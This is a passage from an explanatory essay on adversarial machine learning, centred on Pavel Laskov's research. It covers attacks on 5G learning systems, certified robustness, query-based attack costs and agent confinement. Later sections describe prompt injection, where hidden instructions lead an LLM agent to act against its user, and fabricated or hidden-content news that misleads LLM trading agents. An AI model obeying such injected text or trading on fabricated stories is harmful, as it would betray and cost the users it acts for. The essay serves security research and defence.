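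Laskov presented the idea in July 2022 at a Dagstuhl seminar he had organised with Biggio, Carlini and Konrad Rieck. His abstract appears in the seminar report, *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues (2022), and is one of the few texts on threat models that he wrote alone. In it he wrote that classical threat models are "not suitable for the complex 5G ecosystem". The attacker he describes cannot query the model, and the only feedback the attacker may get is a change in how the network responds to the attacker's device, for example in the radio signals the device receives. *Wild Networks* treats even this feedback as too complex to use, because it depends on everyone else in the network.

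No learning system from a real 5G network was available for research, so the group rebuilt six published prototypes with public data, some of it older than 5G.

| Task of the learning system | What the attacker changed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Telling active from background traffic, to assign capacity | Traffic from six devices, about 5% of the network | Three devices strongly affected, three slightly. With altered records in the training data, performance fell across the network once they made up half of the six devices' records |
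| Predicting connection quality from current measurements | Reported signal strength, or volume of traffic | Large loss of accuracy from false signal strength, none from changing only the number of packets or only the number of bytes |
| Predicting connection quality from past values | One reported value a minute | Errors accumulated over ten minutes, and extreme false values did more damage than plausible ones |
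| Recognising how a radio signal encodes data | Random noise in part of the signal | Strong noise defeated both models tested. The random forest was more robust than the neural network |
| Allocating transmission power among 20 devices | Reported position of one device | Other devices in the cell lost 3–20% of their spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, and the attacker's gained about 3% |
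| Assigning capacity from the network's own indicators | Day and hour of use | None |

In the power experiment, the device reported a false position, and the model gave the right answer for that position. A test that counted wrong predictions would have missed the damage.

In earlier work on the same power model, an attacker who controlled all 20 devices reduced spectral efficiency by up to 60% with full knowledge and 20% with query access. The myopic attacker, with one device and a guess, did about as much harm to one of his neighbours as the attacker with query access. For radio signals, by contrast, an attacker with full knowledge and no limits on his changes was far more destructive than the myopic one.

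The group reported that myopic attacks can break five of the six systems, but the five results vary widely. The sixth system was immune because the attacker could not influence the features that determined its decisions. In the second experiment, two standard defences greatly reduced or eliminated the damage, provided the defender had predicted which features the attacker would change. Vaccination also depends on this prediction.

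The measured effects may also overstate what one guess would achieve. The researchers tried manipulations of many strengths and could see which worked best, but a myopic attacker can't see this. He can, though, improve his chances by connecting more devices. Several telecom companies told the group that the attacks were feasible.

### How much knowledge to assume

Many researchers would rather test every system against an attacker who knows everything about it. One argument for this is that secrets leak. Šrndić and Laskov learned most of what they needed about PDFrate from two publications, a public dataset and the service's own output. An attacker can also reconstruct a private model by querying it enough times, although a working group that included Laskov and Carlini noted at the 2022 seminar that this still took a very large number of queries.

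Results for the worst case also last longer, because they still hold if details of the system leak. A defence that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands anyone who knows less and can do no more. This is a good reason to give the attacker full knowledge, as Laskov and his co-authors did in their 2012 poisoning paper.

The opposing case comes from people close to Laskov. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that research had lost touch with how attackers behave. Dagstuhl's seminar web page, *Security of Machine Learning* (2022), lists the paper among the meeting's results. Giovanni Apruzzese worked at the University of Liechtenstein and was also first author on *Wild Networks*. His co-authors on *Real Attackers*, who did not include Laskov, came from Meta, Norton, the security company Robust Intelligence and King's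 College London.

They wrote that, according to the few recorded accounts of real failures, attackers had got past learning systems by guessing or using rough rules of thumb. A model is also only one part of a larger system, and many attackers can't observe its output or even reach it. A spammer on Facebook, for example, faces much more than a single classifier that immediately tells him whether it has blocked his post.

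They examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending learning systems that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% dealt mainly with images. They also quoted the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious trace, rather than finding the best disguise. They therefore wanted threat models to cover the whole system and to include what an attack costs.

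They conceded that nobody can rule out stronger attackers in future. Evidence about present attackers is also thin, since unnoticed attacks leave no record and skilled attackers are presumably harder to notice. Attackers also have no reason to use sophisticated methods while guessing works. If defenders stop the simple attacks, sophisticated ones may become worthwhile, and automation may make them easier to carry out.

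The resources an attack requires seem the better guide for an operator deciding what to fix first. They are a weak basis for calling a system secure, because that claim no longer holds once an attack requires fewer resources.

Laskov's own studies cover most of the range between these positions. The 2013 paper compares full with limited knowledge and finds little difference, which suggests that for detectors like these the worst case is a fair approximation of a realistic one. The PDFrate study replaces the assumption of full knowledge with what an outsider could find out, but its attacker still optimises. Of the attackers in these studies, only the myopic one guesses. At Dagstuhl, Laskov's working group moved some way towards the argument from cost. The group thought it more relevant in practice to ask whether an attacker with only black-box access can succeed within a limited time or budget,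 and favoured the number of queries as a measure of that cost.

### Manipulated news and trading systems

His group's recent work on finance also concerns an attacker who acts through the data a system reads. Some trading programs use a language model to judge whether a news story is good or bad for a company, and buy or sell accordingly. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) examines headlines containing malicious content that human readers can't see but the language model still processes.

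An attacker may not need hidden content. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested ordinary fabricated news on trading agents built on language models, in a simulator with historical market data for 15 stocks. Over 10,000 decisions, the attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average. They required only a public post, without access to the model, capital or expertise. The fabricated stories worked because they had the same marks of credibility as real news, so no filter that looks only at the text can separate the two. The study recommends checking a story's source and limiting how much an agent may trade on it.

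## Whether learning systems can be made secure by design

Defenders who only repair what attackers have broken always act too late to prevent the first damage. A system is secure by design if its resistance to attack comes from the way it is built, not from later repairs. Laskov and Lippmann asked for long-term defensive strategies in their 2010 editorial. Such strategies were a main subject of a workshop at Dagstuhl in September 2012, which Laskov organised with Anthony Joseph and Doug Tygar of Berkeley and Fabio Roli of Cagliari. Blaine Nelson was the coordinator. The 29 participants included Lippmann, Biggio and a representative of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security.

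The organisers and Nelson signed a manifesto, which Schloss Dagstuhl published in 2013. It lists "new formal approaches with provable security guarantees" among research priorities and notes that little such work existed. According to the Schloss Dagstuhl summary of the meeting, participants also wanted a proper definition of security for learning algorithms, and benchmarks to measure it. They discussed using game theory to design algorithms with guarantees. Many wanted people to be able to follow a system's reasoning, so that operators could guide the learning and prevent unintended consequences.

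### The same problems ten years later

Five of the 29 returned for the 2022 seminar that Laskov organised with Biggio, Carlini and Rieck. The four organisers wrote in their report that the field still had no comprehensive theory of secure learning and no established method for designing secure systems, and that most defences "are based on heuristics and lack formal guarantees". They held this view before the meeting, because the sentence about heuristics already appears in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Dagstuhl Seminar 20352*, the description of a seminar with a 2020 number.

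Researchers had made little more progress on the other wishes of 2012. The organisers still listed "Can we formalize 'adversarial robustness'?" among their questions. Researchers now had benchmarks, but a working group that included Apruzzese and the security researcher Vitaly Shmatikov complained that most experiments used standard image collections such as MNIST, which have little in common with learning systems in real use. The group thought this was one reason practitioners seemed not to care about the subject.

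Methods for explaining a model's decisions had also multiplied since 2012. Rieck told the seminar that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that some produce reasonable-looking explanations even for random models. An attacker can manipulate the explanation along with the prediction, so the operator may know less than they would without an explanation.

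### Proofs that a small change cannot matter

Kloft and Laskov's guarantee for the centroid detector depends on the attacker's share of the traffic. Most later guarantees deal with evasion and depend on how much the attacker changes an input. These guarantees, called certificates, are proofs that no change smaller than a radius *r* alters the model's answer for a particular input.

The most widely studied method is randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so it can barely shift the vote. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) gives the radius as

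*r* = (*σ*/2) · [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)],

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is a lower bound on the winning answer's share of the vote and *p*₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32.

The defender can only estimate the shares from a sample, so a large radius requires many noisy copies. If all of 200 copies get the same answer, he can be 99.9% confident that its true share is at least 96.6%, which gives a radius of 0.46. With 10,000 unanimous copies, fifty times as many, the radius rises only to 0.80. Stronger noise also increases the radius, but it makes the copies harder to classify.

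*LipNeXt* (2026) criticises smoothing because it takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model for each image, and because a small share of the certificates, typically below 0.1%, may be wrong. The paper considers even that share too high for security-critical uses. Its alternative is a network whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. If the winning class leads by *m* points and a change of one unit in the input can reduce the lead by at most *L* points, no change smaller than *m*/*L* can alter the answer, and no sampling is necessary. At the 2022 seminar, Antonio Cinà and Maura Pintor said that rigorous methods were still difficult to scale to modern deep learning. *LipNeXt* makes real progress on this problem by extending its method to models with a billion parameters.

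The certified changes are still small. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and measures a change by adding up the changes to all the colour values. A method from 2020 classified 69.8% of the images correctly with a certificate of radius 0.5, but only 29.2% with a certificate of radius 3. If colour values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white already amounts to a change of 3. The new method certifies more images than standard smoothing and is almost ten times faster, but its certificates still depend on this kind of distance.

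Researchers have also applied certificates to intrusion detection, the field in which Laskov began. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared certified accuracy with the results of actual attacks prepared on a substitute model. The share of attacks the detector withstood exceeded its certified accuracy in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from how the two figures are calculated, since the attack test left out inputs that the detector misclassified even without an attack. The rest could mean that the certificates are too cautious or that the attacks were too weak. The paper rightly treats the comparison as a consistency check and relies on the proof for the guarantee.

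A certificate also applies only to the model it was calculated for. Malware detectors need frequent updates, and each updated model needs new certificates. Another working group at the 2022 seminar looked at how to update these detectors without making them forget old malware. It found that the existing methods were heuristics tested only by experiment, and that they mostly ignored the possibility of an attacker.

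### Training against an opponent

Certificates measure how robust a finished model is. A defender can also take the attacker into account while training it. Ordinary training chooses the weights *w* that give the smallest total error on the training examples. Worst-case training, which researchers call robust optimisation, assumes that an attacker will first alter each example as harmfully as he can:

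minimise over *w* the sum of max error(*w*, *x*′, *y*),

where *x*′ ranges over all the altered versions of an example *x* that the threat model allows and *y* is the correct answer.

The toy spam filter blocks messages that score 4 or more. An advertisement for cheap pills scores 5, but the spammer can get it through by adding "meeting" (−1) and "invoice" (−2). Worst-case training might shrink both weights to −0.5, so that the advertisement still scores 4 with both words added and the filter blocks it. But the filter would then also block an honest pharmacy's invoice for cheap pills, because its score would rise from 3 to 4.5.

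For a filter this simple, the defender can calculate the worst permitted alteration exactly and so knows that none will succeed. He usually can't do this for a large neural network, so he trains it against the strongest attack he can run. This may make the network much harder to fool, but a better attack may still succeed.

Worst-case training is based on the assumption that the spammer wants the filter to fail as badly as possible. A real spammer wants to make money, and every reassuring word he adds may make his advertisement less convincing. In the game-theoretic approach discussed in 2012, each side has its own costs and rewards, and the aim is to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The arms race would stop there, but only if the defender has the spammer's costs and options right, which isn't the case if, for example, the spammer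 puts his text into a picture and the game didn't include that move.

In 2011, the year before their paper on poisoning support vector machines, Laskov, Nelson and Biggio worked on making learning systems more robust. Traditional methods treat errors in training data as accidents, which tend to point in different directions and partly cancel out, but an attacker can make all of his errors point the same way. Their short paper *Understanding the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments* made such deliberate corruption part of the theory of learning and derived a new criterion for how well a classifier resists it.

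The same year, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert a support vector machine. They proposed a simple correction to the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between training examples from which the machine calculates its boundary. One can derive a correction of this type by assuming that each label, written as +1 or −1, is wrong with probability *μ*, independently of the others. The machine multiplies each similarity by the labels of the two examples. On average, wrong labels shrink the product of two different examples' labels to (1 − 2*μ*)² of its true value, while a label multiplied by itself is always 1. If *μ* is 10%, the defender would therefore count the similarity between different examples at 64% of its original value. The machine then tends to rely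 on more examples, so a single false label does less damage.

The study was presented as preliminary. Its correction assumes that label errors are random, but an attacker picks the labels that do the most harm. The correction therefore makes an attack harder without limiting what the attacker can achieve.

### Making attacks expensive

Physical security usually aims to make a break-in more trouble than it is worth, though a burglar can still get past most locks. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies this view, which it takes from the computer scientist Butler Lampson, to learning systems. Under this view, defenders try to make successful attacks harder and weigh the cost of protection against the cost of recovering from an attack.

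Laskov's working group at the 2022 seminar, "Letting attackers pay for the beer", tried to find a way to measure that threshold. Its other members were Carlini, David Freeman of Facebook, Kevin Roundy of NortonLifeLock and Wieland Brendel of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The group started by observing that only a handful of defences do substantially better than an undefended model against an attacker with white-box access. Many more might be good enough against an attacker with only black-box access and a limited budget, but researchers had no agreed way to measure this.

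The simplest candidate measure was the number of inputs, or queries, the attacker must submit before one gets through. The group also considered how much computing the attacker does, since he can save queries by doing more work on a model of his own, and how much work the defender does, for example in averaging over several noisy versions of each input. Any figure depends on how much of the model's output the attacker sees and how far he may change the input. If the operator bans accounts that submit many similar inputs, the attacker needs more accounts, and the defence then depends on detecting fake ones. The group found no measure that suits every case but agreed that the average or median number of queries would be useful in most. It advised against including the attacker's computing and the defender's work unless a real application requires it, because they are hard to quantify.

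The right statistic depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten forbidden files need 20, 60, 500, 3,000, 9,000, 11,000, 25,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 200,000 queries to get past a filter. The median is 10,000, which is a fair guide to the effort facing a pirate who has to get one particular film past a copyright filter. Someone who wants to post nude images and doesn't care which ones can try up to 20 queries on each file, and will get one through after at most 200. A defence that doubled the median would not stop him if the easiest file still needed only 20 queries. For attackers like him, the group recommended looking at a low percentile.

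The group left open whether small modifications would be enough to make existing black-box attacks "close to impossible". For example, the operator could add some randomness to the model, reveal only its final decision, or remember past inputs and recognise near-copies of them. The members generally assumed that randomness would fairly easily stop attacks that rely on the final decision alone, but they knew of no close analysis of this.

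Randomness alone seems to slow an attacker down rather than stop him. If it makes the model give the wrong answer 30% of the time, an attacker who repeats each query 15 times and takes the majority answer is wrong only about 5% of the time. A 30% error rate would also be intolerable for honest users. Keeping a record of similar inputs would make the repetition easy to detect, so the two measures should work better together.

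A more basic weakness of counting queries is that it leaves out work done offline. Šrndić and Laskov prepared their PDF files offline and submitted each one to PDFrate only after finishing it. A measure based on queries would rate PDFrate as extremely easy to attack, and slowing down repeated queries would not have protected it. A query count obtained with the best known attack can also fall as soon as somebody finds a better one. The group therefore asked whether researchers could prove a minimum number of queries that any attacker would need, which would turn the measurement into a guarantee.

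### Confining a model that can be fooled

Some recent designs assume that an attacker will mislead the model, and limit the consequences. They are meant for agents, which are programs that use a language model to read emails or web pages and then act for the user with tools such as a mail account. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

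*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that better training and better detection of attacks will probably remain heuristic and therefore brittle. It proposes building agents so that once they have read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. Agents built this way can't do everything a general-purpose agent can.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, applies a similar principle. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address given in a document. One language model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. Another reads the document and extracts the address, but cannot use tools. An ordinary program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the data against security rules before every use of a tool. If an attacker has replaced the address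 in the document, the program can block the report from being sent there. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, with comparable performance on the tasks.

In November 2026, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* added a definition of security that a computer can check by proof. It compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safety checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Within a stated threat model, the real agent must be at least as secure as the imaginary one, whatever its own model does. The designer doesn't have to list which information the agent may release, because the standard is how the task runs without an injection. This is close to the worst-case analysis, explicit assumptions and proof that Kloft and Laskov wanted for learning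 algorithms, although the proof here concerns the system around the model.

Confinement works less well when a system has to rely on the model's decisions. A malware detector has to classify untrusted files, and if it wrongly passes one, the harm comes from a decision it was supposed to make. The fabricated news stories that misled trading agents contained no instructions that an agent could refuse to follow, so they would presumably mislead the imaginary agent too. In such cases the designer can only limit the consequences, for example by opening files in an isolated environment or capping the size of a trade.

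### Whether guarantees can end the arms race

The case for guarantees starts from Kloft and Laskov's point that experiments cannot establish security. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, so it ends the arms race over those attacks, because attackers gain nothing by searching for new ones.

Critics reply that attackers will violate the assumptions behind a security proof. A certificate that covers only small changes does little to stop a malware author, who can rewrite as much of his program as he likes provided it still works. Šrndić made the related point at the 2022 seminar that nobody can fully deduce what a program will do from its file, so a detector that examines files has only a proxy for the behaviour it is meant to catch. A proof about the file's features does not carry over to that behaviour. A certificate also shows only that the model's answer stays the same, and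 that answer may have been wrong to begin with. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress has been slow even on the narrow problem of robustness to small changes.

The critics seem right about certificates for images and malware, where nobody can force an attacker to keep changes small. Their objection is weaker where the defender can enforce the limit. A website can restrict how much of its training data comes from any one source, and the program that runs CaMeL's plan can block a tool. An attacker then has to defeat the enforcement, by opening thousands of fake accounts or finding a bug in the program. Those are old problems in computer security, and defenders have much more practice with them than with repairing a neural network.
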